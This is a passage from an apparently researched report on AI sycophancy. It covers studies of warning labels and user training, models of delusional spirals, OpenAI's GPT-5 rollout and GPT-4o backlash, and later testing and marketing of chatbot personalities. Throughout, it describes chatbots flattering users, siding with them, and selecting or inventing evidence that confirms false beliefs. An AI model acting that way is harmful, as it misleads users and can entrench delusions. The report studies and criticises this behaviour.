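| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |
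| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection" because they change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. The evidence for this gap is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The warnings' estimated effects on people's belief that they were right are only slightly smaller than their effects on perceived objectivity. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. Their results are compatible with the warnings having reduced this belief by up to 0.19 or 0.20, so a small but worthwhile benefit remains possible.

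A large benefit is very unlikely, however, even though people could see the warning throughout the conversation. Someone who read an article about AI flattery last year has a much weaker reminder. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite *Inoculating Citizens Against Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026), which found that warning labels didn't stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

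The warnings may have done so little for several reasons. Sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, validated and cared for, and people with a banner felt this just as much as people without one. People also tend to think that others are more easily biased than they are. And the warning was general. People needed to know whether they were wrong this time, but they learned only that the chatbot might validate them when they were wrong.

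The small drop in how likely people said they were to return may be more relevant to a company. It suggests that awareness could slightly reduce demand for a sycophantic chatbot even if the chatbot sways its users as much as before.

### Teaching people to ask better questions

Training could work better than a warning because it gives people something to do about the problem. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene tested this in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) with 60 people who had little experience with chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before watching training videos and twice afterwards.

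Everyone watched a video that introduced AI and explained sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts. The other learned to watch for agreement and bias, and to use techniques such as leaving their assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

After users received the specialised training, the chatbot was much less likely to repeat their wrong items at the same place in the ranking. But the frequency with which its advice included those items anywhere changed little relative to the other group, and users' final rankings did not improve significantly. The trial was small, and it tested the extra training rather than awareness alone, because both groups had learned about sycophancy.

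The result also suggests a limit to what users can do. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that a language model may repeat what a user has written because it is in the conversation, even if training has not taught the model to please anyone. When a user asks for criticism, the original mistake is still in the chat, so the model may still repeat it.

### A user who subtracts the flattery

Two theoretical models seem to lead to opposite conclusions about whether knowing about flattery protects users from it. In the optimistic model, by Conlon and Schwardmann, users know roughly how much a chatbot slants its advice and correct for it. They use the model to explain why slanted advice brought people's decisions closer together in their experiment.

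Suppose Ana and Ben are each deciding what share of their savings to put in a stock fund. Ana leans towards 70% and Ben towards 30%. The chatbot's information points to 50%, but it shifts its advice 10 points towards whatever the user favours, so it recommends 60% to Ana and 40% to Ben. Both expect this shift and undo it, which gives them 50%. If they weigh the corrected advice and their own opinion equally, Ana chooses 60% and Ben 40%. The gap between them falls from 40 points to 20, even though the chatbot flattered them both.

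The trouble starts when the chatbot is more sycophantic than they expect.

| Actual slant | Slant they expect | Advice to Ana and Ben | After correction | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | – | 70% and 30% | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 60% and 40% | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 70% and 30% | 60% and 40% | 65% and 35% | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 80% and 20% | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 40 |
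| 20 | 20 | 70% and 30% | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% | 20 |

In general, the advice changes the gap by *w* × [2(*β* − *b*) − *D*], where *w* is the weight people give the advice, *β* is the actual slant, *b* is the slant they expect and *D* is the original gap. Only the unexpected part of the slant widens the gap. In the last row, the chatbot is twice as sycophantic as in the second, but Ana and Ben expect this and make the same choices. Public awareness would therefore be very valuable if it brought people's expectations closer to the truth.

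The model fits that experiment's findings that the advice narrowed differences more among frequent AI users and less when the chatbot was more sycophantic. But Conlon and Schwardmann present the model as a way to reconcile their results, and the experiment didn't directly test whether people subtract anything. Participants also didn't clearly get better at correcting for the slant over time. The baseline advice narrowed the gap by 0.18 standard deviations in the first five decisions and 0.24 in the last five, a difference that could be due to chance.

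### A user who reasons perfectly and is still misled

Chandra and colleagues built their model to study delusions. In it, a user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are dangerous, and starts out 50% sure. In each round of conversation, the user voices an opinion, and the more they believe the claim, the more likely they are to agree with it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. It reports one at random or, when being sycophantic, reports whatever most supports the opinion the user just voiced, even if it has to make something up. The user then updates their belief by the rules of probability.

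A user who doesn't know about sycophancy might start out 50% sure of a false claim. One report in its favour raises that to 60%. The user is then more likely to voice agreement, which makes a sycophantic chatbot more likely to offer further support. Once reports for the claim outnumber those against it by 12, the user is over 99% sure of it, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but happened in half of conversations when every reply was sycophantic.

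They then let the user know everything about how the chatbot works except how often it is sycophantic, which the user has to work out from its replies. This made spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy. But spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, they became less common because the user could see that the chatbot agreed with everything and stopped relying on it.

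Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence didn't solve the problem either. A chatbot that could only choose which true facts to mention misled informed users more often than one that could make facts up, probably because selective facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how much such selection can hinder real people. Participants in its experiment had to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. People who saw random examples of the rule found it nearly five times as often as people who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot did no better than one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

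### Why the two models disagree

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Conlon and Schwardmann measure how people's choices change on average, while Chandra and colleagues count rare disasters. Both can be right, because advice that helps most people can still badly mislead a few.

The disasters must also be rare if the user reasons perfectly. Someone who weighs evidence correctly and is 99% sure must be right about 99 times out of 100. So an informed user who starts at 50% can end up 99% sure of a false claim in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. Still, 1% of a very large number of users is many people. The model shows that awareness can't remove the risk completely, but it doesn't show that awareness is useless.

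The models also differ in how sycophancy changes information. Ana and Ben's chatbot adds a slant to an honest estimate, so anyone who knows the slant can recover the estimate. The chatbot in the delusion model omits evidence or replaces it with something false, and knowing this doesn't let the user recover the missing facts. Real chatbots do some of both. If a chatbot says "your plan is excellent, though the rent looks high," a sensible user can discount the exaggerated praise, but if it never mentions the rent, discounting the praise won't tell the user that the rent looks high.

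The length of the conversation matters too. Ana and Ben each get one piece of advice, whereas the other user has 100 rounds in which the chatbot's replies affect what they say next. The optimistic model therefore better fits a quick question about a tax bill, while the pessimistic model better fits months of conversation about a conspiracy theory or a grievance.

Both models leave out the pleasure of being flattered, because they assume users want only to be accurate and apply what they know to every reply. Chan and Sengupta's participants knew the leaflet was flattering them and still chose the store's coupon more often once some time had passed. The warning-label experiment doesn't fit the idea of subtraction especially well either, since a warning should increase the slant people expect and so reduce the chatbot's influence. Perhaps people already expected some slant and the banner told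 them little new, or perhaps they accepted that chatbots flatter people in general but didn't think it applied to their own quarrel.

The delusion model also suggests that if companies respond to complaints by making their chatbots only somewhat less sycophantic, some users could be worse off. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. If a chatbot that sometimes invents evidence went from 70% to 40%, unsuspecting users would be safer, but informed users could be at slightly greater risk because the remaining sycophancy would be harder to detect.

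## What happened when ChatGPT became less flattering?

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, a model it had trained to be less sycophantic. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and most of them got the new model whether they wanted it or not. This is the closest thing to a market test of a less flattering chatbot, because users were asking their own questions and could complain, cancel a subscription or switch to a rival's app. But OpenAI changed several other things in the same week, so the effect of less flattery is hard to isolate.

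### The launch and the complaints

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and reports that it gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. OpenAI also conceded that reducing sycophancy can "come with reductions in user satisfaction". This admission matters because the company has far more data on this than any outside researcher, but OpenAI didn't publish how large the reductions were.

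OpenAI hoped GPT-5 would feel like chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence", but for many people on Reddit it didn't. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two groups of critics. Some had lost a way of working that depended on a particular model, or suspected that ChatGPT's new automatic switching was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Others felt they had lost someone, including a user whose post got 10,000 upvotes. The user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a "warmth and understanding that felt... human".

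The people quoted wrote about warmth, understanding and friendship, not flattery. But they may also have been describing agreement without recognising it, since those who picked the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment tended to feel that it understood them best. The complaints alone don't show whether people missed the warmth or the agreement.

Many complaints were unrelated to GPT-5's personality. Users also found its answers too short and its responses slow, and even paying customers could send fewer prompts, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025). Some suspected that OpenAI was cutting costs. The automatic switching also broke for part of the launch period, so some people first tried the less flattering model when it wasn't working properly. Altman admitted in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced that this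 fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

People may also have been reacting to the suddenness of the change. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, even Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 arrived. Platformer notes that some users missed o3, a model built for slow, careful reasoning, and that about 200 people had held a mock funeral in San Francisco that month for Anthropic's retired Claude 3 models. Users had protested in April when ChatGPT suddenly became more flattering, and did so again in August when it suddenly became less so. Both reactions fit the idea that people have a preferred level of agreement, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people dislike abrupt changes to something they use every day.

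### The return of GPT-4o and a warmer GPT-5

OpenAI gave in the day after the launch. On 8 August, Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer it. He also doubled their usage limits for GPT-5. GPT-4o came back that weekend, but users had to turn on a setting for "legacy models" to see it. The following week OpenAI put it in the main menu for all paying users, as Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* describes. Free users did not get it back.

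Altman wrote that some people were more attached to particular models than they had been to earlier kinds of technology. He said that withdrawing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake, but he did not say the same about making GPT-5 less sycophantic.

On 15 August, OpenAI announced a "warmer and friendlier" GPT-5. Its post, quoted by Dataconomy, said users would notice "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery". OpenAI also said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but it didn't publish them.

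It is doubtful that these touches differ from flattery. A chatbot trained to say "good question" more often will say it about some questions that aren't good, which is mild but unearned praise. Users had also been mocking openings like this for months. Still, a stock compliment does much less harm than telling someone they were right to stop taking their medication, so OpenAI may have chosen a fairly safe way to respond to the complaints, as long as the added warmth didn't also make the chatbot agree with users more.

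OpenAI doesn't seem to have thought the protesters were typical. Search Engine Journal quotes the company as wanting a personality warmer than GPT-5's first one but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". If OpenAI believed most users found GPT-4o annoying, it restored the model for a minority.

### Code Orange

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of it from four people with access to OpenAI's internal messages. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

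This is the most direct evidence that people inside OpenAI thought the less flattering model was hurting the company. Turley could see usage figures that nobody outside the company had. But "safer" covers much more than "less sycophantic". GPT-5 also pushed back against delusional thinking, and in an update on 3 October OpenAI trained it to recognise distress and calm those conversations. In a comparison that month by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Any of these changes could make a chatbot less absorbing for some people.

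The Information reports that other employees had noticed that big improvements to the underlying model used to bring a surge in usage, but in 2025 most people didn't seem to care about the extra intelligence. On this account, GPT-5 failed to win users over because it was better at things few of them needed, and it might have disappointed them even with GPT-4o's personality.

OpenAI had declared another code orange earlier that year, over sycophancy. Schechner and colleagues report that in the spring it devoted more people and resources to understanding the problem. About six months later, executives used a code orange to tell staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth. The two aims don't have to conflict, but the easiest way to speed up growth may be to worry less about sycophancy.

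### Code red

The pressure grew in November, when Google released Gemini 3, which overtook OpenAI's models on the LM Arena leaderboard. In early December, Altman declared a "code red". He told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT.

Altman's first priority was to make "better use of user signals" and reach the top of leaderboards like LM Arena, even though such signals had helped make GPT-4o so sycophantic. People who worked on GPT-4o told the *Journal* that early versions trained heavily on these signals had improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But when OpenAI put one on LM Arena anonymously, it did far better than expected. Voters may have liked its clarity or manner, but they don't seem to have preferred it because it was much more capable.

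Futurism's Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, interprets the memo as a decision to pursue engagement even if this makes the models more sycophantic, which is a stronger claim than the published quotations support. Altman also wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and able to answer a wider range of questions, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it balances user feedback with expert review, and that it had adjusted its training to keep the feedback from having too much influence. Altman apparently believed the company could now get the higher engagement without the worst sycophancy.

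He may have been right, but neither of his targets would show it if he was wrong, because a more flattering model could raise daily use and do better on LM Arena. Competition also affected when OpenAI released models. Executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, which came out that month.

### The people who still chose GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier restored the model because some paying users preferred its "conversational style and warmth" and needed time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to other models. This feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

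OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite loud protests from its remaining users. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the retirement, one of the hosts said that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people built their own versions using OpenAI's service for developers, where the model was still available.

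The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o, mainly because most of the people it counts couldn't choose the model. *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users* (Malik, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers that February. If subscribers made up the same share of daily users, about 5.6%, 0.1% of all daily users would be about 1.8% of those who could select GPT-4o. Subscribers probably use ChatGPT more often than other people, which would lower this estimate, to about 0.7% if they made up 15% of daily users.

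The figure also excludes people who had already left and, on any given day, those who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week. Some who wanted its warmth had probably settled for a friendlier GPT-5.2. People who chose GPT-4o also didn't always get it, because from October ChatGPT sent conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This would have affected some of the people most attached to GPT-4o.

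Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users was probably several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates 100,000, but this assumes only 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions in April 2025.

The protests have the opposite problem, because people who have lost something they love are much more likely to post about it than people who didn't notice the change, and one person can send many messages. The Reddit post's 10,000 upvotes amount to one for every 70,000 weekly users. OpenAI's analysis after GPT-5's release found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in only 0.15% of users, though that would still be about 1.2 million people.

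Someone might also have kept GPT-4o out of habit or to write fiction, not for its flattery. And someone who wanted more agreement might still have picked GPT-5.2 because it was better at everything else. People were choosing between two whole products, so we can't tell from their choices how much they would give up for a more agreeable one.

OpenAI kept adjusting the tone of its newer models. According to its release notes, it gave GPT-5.2 a more conversational default personality on 22 January and a "more measured and grounded" tone on 10 February, three days before it withdrew GPT-4o. In March it responded to user feedback by cutting unnecessary caveats, and then removed teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Users' complaints were leading the company to make its chatbot friendlier and to drop some of the tricks that keep people talking.

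### Did people use ChatGPT less?

The figures OpenAI has announced or shared internally don't clearly show that ChatGPT's growth slowed soon after August 2025. Growth should have slowed if large numbers of people had rejected the less flattering model.

| Date | Weekly users | Average monthly gain since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | – |
| 4 August 2025, just before GPT-5 | 700 million | About 50 million |
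| October 2025 | 800 million | 35–50 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | 20–25 million |
| July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion | About 20 million |
| 2 November 2026 | 1.2 billion | About 100 million over the last two months |

The first two figures come from Turley, whom Willison (2025) quotes, and the October one comes from The Keyword. The July figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), and ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises the November announcement. All the figures are rounded, so the monthly gains are approximate. They suggest growth held up fairly well in the first two months after GPT-5's release, then slowed over the winter, when Google was gaining ground. By autumn 2026, long after GPT-4o had gone, ChatGPT was growing faster than before GPT-5.

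The number of weekly users is a crude measure, though. Someone who used to talk to ChatGPT for two hours a day and now asks it one question a week counts the same as before. The total can also hold steady while existing users leave, if enough new ones join.

The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that average daily use of ChatGPT in the United States fell from 28 minutes on 30 July to 20.5 in late October. Among Gen Z users it fell from 31 minutes to 18, according to Apptopia's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* All Global News reports in *ChatGPT Mobile App Download & Usage Declining* that the average user also opened the app about a fifth less often than in July, while the rate at which Americans abandoned it had stabilised. People seem to have stayed but used ChatGPT less, as one would expect if it had become less gratifying.

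But the timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Growth in new downloads started to slow after April, well before GPT-5 came out, and use peaked eight days before the release. Apptopia dates the slowdown in engagement to mid-September, a month after OpenAI had made GPT-5 warmer, and points to new image and video tools, especially Google's Nano Banana image generator. Measuring from the single highest day also exaggerates any later fall. *ChatGPT’s mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* mentions changes to the model's character, alongside competition, but only as a possible cause.

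Less time in the app could be a sign of success. OpenAI added a warning about overuse in the week of the launch and later encouraged people to take breaks during long sessions. GPT-5's shorter answers also take less time to read.

### Subscribers and market share

Subscriptions are a better test of what people value, because they cost money. OpenAI reported that January and February 2026 were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers. It retired GPT-4o in the middle of this period, so losing the model didn't put off most potential customers. But these figures cover only new subscriptions, and Bloomberg reported that cancellations were still a challenge in April.

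ChatGPT lost market share because its rivals were growing faster, though its own user base wasn't shrinking. From August to November 2025, Gemini's monthly users grew by 30% and ChatGPT's by about 6%, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT*. By the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Digital Today reports that this was the first time ChatGPT had fallen below half, but that it still had 1.1 billion monthly users.

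The apparent size of the loss depends on what analysts count. In October 2026, Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) put ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic at 56.4%, using data from Similarweb. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives a far higher figure for September, based on web and app sessions across six chatbots. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month counts as one monthly user of each, but almost all of their sessions are with ChatGPT.

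Many people also add a second chatbot without giving up the first. Apptopia found that one in five AI users had more than one app, according to Fortune (2026). They may use different tools for different tasks, so a fall in ChatGPT's share doesn't mean that people rejected its personality.

There is also no evidence that those who switched wanted more agreement. The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* reports that OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic mainly in coding and among business customers. These customers have little use for a chatbot that praises bad code. Google gained users after its image generator became popular. None of the market data separate people who left because ChatGPT was too cold from people who wanted better image generation.

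### What can be attributed to less flattery

The main difficulty is how many other things changed between July and December 2025.

| When | What changed | How it could have affected users |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | A warning about overuse | Shorter sessions |
| 7 August | Removal of older models and the menu for choosing them | Disrupted work, anger at losing a choice |
| Launch period | Faulty automatic switching | GPT-5 seemed less capable |
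| August | Shorter answers and tighter usage limits | Fewer messages, less reading time |
| August and September | Rival image and video tools | More time in other apps |
| October | New training for conversations about distress | Less absorbing emotional conversations |
| November | Gemini 3 | A stronger competitor for everyday tasks |

It is reasonable to attribute some of the August complaints to GPT-5's cooler manner, because users said that was the problem, some chose the old model when OpenAI offered it again, and OpenAI changed the new one within eight days. It is much harder to say how many of the people who complained missed being agreed with. The fall in time spent and the loss of market share can't be confidently attributed to reduced flattery, because other explanations are at least as good.

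Any effect on the total number of users was also too small to stop ChatGPT from growing. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that users will abandon a more candid chatbot. But ChatGPT may still have lost some users by becoming more candid. OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and losing even 2% or 3% of users would matter a great deal to a company aiming for 5% more, though the loss would barely show in rounded public figures.

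OpenAI could probably answer this question. When it made GPT-5 warmer in August, it could have compared return visits and cancellations between users who had the new tone and users who didn't yet. If it ran such a test, it has not published the results. Its managers' decisions are only weak evidence of what they believed. They brought GPT-4o back for paying users, made GPT-5 friendlier for everyone, and set higher targets for daily use, but never made GPT-4o the default again.

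## Have AI companies changed how they train, test and sell their models?

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and published scores showing a large improvement. But when economists asked 102 models from 17 companies the same questions, every model favoured the user's side, and the economists found no clear improvement after 2024. Both findings can be right, because a company can remove the most blatant sycophancy without changing the milder slant in everyday answers.

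### New rules and a new reward

OpenAI already had a written rule against flattering users when it released HH, so a rule alone is weak evidence of how a model will behave. The company has since made its Model Spec more specific. In October 2025, it added examples of how a model should respond to delusional or ungrounded beliefs by acknowledging the person's feelings without reinforcing the belief. It also added a section discouraging behaviour that could make users emotionally reliant on the chatbot. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. These additions address kinds of agreement that do more harm than praise does.

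OpenAI also changed its training. In April 2025, it had rewarded GPT-4o for answers that earned a thumbs-up. For GPT-5, it added a reward meant to discourage sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, then used the score as a reward signal. In April, OpenAI had hurriedly edited ChatGPT's system prompt. The same card says such prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than this later stage of training does.

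The card gives results from two tests. In the first, OpenAI gave its models a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could provoke a bad answer. Lower scores are better. The standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, which matches the figure of under 6% that OpenAI announced at launch, and the slower "thinking" model scored 0.040. In the second, OpenAI checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

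The A/B results are the better evidence, because the messages came from real users and OpenAI hadn't picked them to provoke sycophancy. But OpenAI called the results preliminary and gave only the relative change. A 70% reduction could be a fall from 10% of answers to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%, and the first would matter much more. In the card's section on sycophancy, OpenAI also doesn't define which behaviours count or explain whether the tests and the training used different scoring methods. If the methods were similar, GPT-5 had in effect been trained to do well on the tests.

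These scores also describe a personality that lasted only eight days, and OpenAI gave no new score when it made GPT-5 warmer.

*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, endorses Steven Adler's concern that training against obvious sycophancy can teach a model a subtler kind. It still calls GPT-5 a large short-term improvement because GPT-4o was so extremely sycophantic. The long-term concern is reasonable, because people in Sun and Wang's experiment found agreement more authentic without praise.

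### What the later tests measure

GPT-5's card reported the kind of sycophancy test that OpenAI had lacked in April 2025, but OpenAI has not reported a sycophancy score with every major release since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 card for ChatGPT's new default models, has sections on mental health, jailbreaks, medical answers and factual errors, but none on sycophancy. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opened with the seven "most important things to know" about the launch's safety, which include hacking, misaligned behaviour and how well OpenAI can monitor the model's reasoning, but not sycophancy.

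OpenAI may still test for sycophancy before each release. But without regular published scores, nobody outside the company can tell whether the improvement it reported for GPT-5 has lasted.

The August card does report on emotional reliance, which OpenAI started testing after GPT-5's launch. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced the test in October 2025, alongside changes made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. In the 2026 version, simulated users hold long conversations with the model and try to get it to break OpenAI's policy. The model ChatGPT had used since June followed the policy in 98.9% of its messages, compared with 96.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.5% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI considers Sol's result comparable to its predecessor's, and saw no increase in policy-breaking answers when it tried the model on real users. The simulated conversations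 are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary messages encourage dependence.

Emotional reliance and sycophancy overlap but differ. A chatbot that encourages a lonely person to ring a friend could pass the test for emotional reliance even if it has just agreed that the person's ex-wife is to blame for all their problems.

The tests for factual errors are also relevant to sycophancy. One uses conversations that ChatGPT users flagged as containing mistakes, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors on these than the model it replaced. Using feedback this way is safer than rewarding a model for every thumbs-up, because each flagged claim can be checked. But users can only flag the errors they notice, and they can easily miss an error that confirms what they already believe.

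Comparing scores over time is also difficult. OpenAI warns that results from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the August results, because its policies, graders and test questions keep changing. Comparing companies is harder still, since each can choose its own questions and decide what counts as sycophantic. If one company reported a score of 0.05 and another 0.10, the first company's model would not necessarily be half as sycophantic as the second's.

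### How OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's personality

OpenAI's announcements and release notes describe how it changed the default version of ChatGPT after GPT-5, and usually why.

| Date | Model | Change to the default | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer | Users wanted AI that is enjoyable to talk to |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | More conversational, better at adapting its tone | Smoother, more natural exchanges |
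| 10 February | GPT-5.2 | More measured and grounded | A tone that suits the conversation |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 | Fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases | User feedback |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 | Fewer teasing phrases | Better tone in follow-ups |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 | Warmer, more concise, fewer emoji | Users wanted concise answers |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 | More natural, fewer long or bulleted answers | Better style and quality |
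| 6 August | GPT-5.6 | More focused answers, more reliable facts | Better everyday conversations |

Overall, OpenAI moved towards a friendlier chatbot with fewer irritating habits. February's update was the main step towards restraint. None of the reasons in the table is about sycophancy, though OpenAI did make one claim about it. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a statement that the 28 May version improved on "sycophancy, factuality, and multilingual performance". The statement gave no figure, and OpenAI didn't mention sycophancy in its release note for the same update.

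Some of these changes could affect how readily models agree with users, as well as their tone. A caveat can be the only criticism in an answer, although many are padding and OpenAI described the ones it cut in March as unnecessary. OpenAI wrote that problems of tone and flow "don't always show up in benchmarks", and the same is true of missing objections.

The May update also made ChatGPT draw more on what users had already shared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) promised better use of this context, and the company extended the change to free users in June. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) points out that such changes could make people rely on ChatGPT more. They might also make it more sycophantic, since OpenAI found in 2025 that memory had this effect in some cases. People who want an answer unaffected by their history can use a temporary chat, which by default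 ignores memories and custom instructions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. This is easier than borrowing a partner's account, as one Reddit user did to get a fresh opinion.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the day it released GPT-5 in August 2025, which led to a backlash. The company seems to have learned from this to replace models more gradually. When it introduced GPT-5.5 Instant, it let paying users keep the previous default for three months.

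### Whether the settings change agreement or only tone

With GPT-5.1, OpenAI also gave users more control over how ChatGPT sounds. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.1, aiming for ‘smarter, warmer’ conversations* lists six base styles (Default, Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky) and controls for warmth, conciseness and emoji. The company had promised a choice of personalities after April 2025. Offering one is a sensible response to users who want different things, because a programmer can turn off the cheerfulness without taking it away from someone who enjoys it.

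It is less clear whether lowering the warmth gets users more honest advice. OpenAI's January 2026 release note describes that month's change to the default personality as a "system prompt update", which suggests that it can set a style by giving the same model different instructions. If the optional styles work the same way, they may mostly affect wording, and a model that has learned to side with its user could still do so in the Efficient or Quirky style.

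But instructions can also change how much a model agrees. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, one extra line of instructions made the chatbot's arguments much more one-sided. That line, though, was an instruction to build people's confidence in what they were leaning towards, whereas a warmth setting is presumably only an instruction to be friendlier. Of the six styles, Candid is the most likely to reduce agreement, if its instructions are to disagree and not just to be blunt.

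The warmth setting could unintentionally make a model agree with users more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training a model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, and asking for warmth in the prompt might have a similar but weaker effect. OpenAI could test this by giving the model the same false claims and one-sided accounts of quarrels in every style. Its August 2026 card reports results for each model, but not for each style.

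Settings may also change the feedback OpenAI gets. Users who dislike flattery can switch to Candid and stop complaining, while those who like it or don't notice it stay with the default. The default would then seem more popular even if it were no more honest than before.

### Less flattery as a selling point

OpenAI has mostly promoted its new default models as pleasant and useful rather than as willing to disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* (2025) listed "warmer" first among the improvements to the company's most-used model. The company's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant, reproduced by ForkLog (2026), promised a "warmer, more natural tone" and added "We think you'll love chatting with it". By August 2026 OpenAI had shifted its emphasis to accuracy, and its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promised paying users more reliable facts and more focused answers.

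OpenAI advertises the removal of habits that people mock. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that one aim of GPT-5.3 Instant was to make chats feel less "cringe". Public awareness seems to have had its most visible effect on marketing here, since a company gains little by promising to remove a habit nobody has noticed.

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it presented reduced flattery as one of the model's selling points. Anthropic has also discussed the problem publicly. *Sycophancy and the Mirror* (Labourdette, 2026) describes a video in which Kira, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, explains why models tell people what they seem to want to hear. Admitting this weakness can make a company look trustworthy and may teach users something, but it is not evidence that Claude is less prone to sycophancy.

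Companies also take fairly little risk by promising less flattery. Customers can check a new chatbot's tone within minutes, but they could take months to find out that it still leaves out the best argument against their plan.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an independent audit of Google's models, scored 8,830 answers from three generations of Gemini, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. The average rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3. The rise was small by the usual statistical standards and concentrated in particular models and kinds of question. Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than Gemini 2.5, as Google implied in its pitch, but no better than Gemini 2.0.

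### The same questions for 102 models

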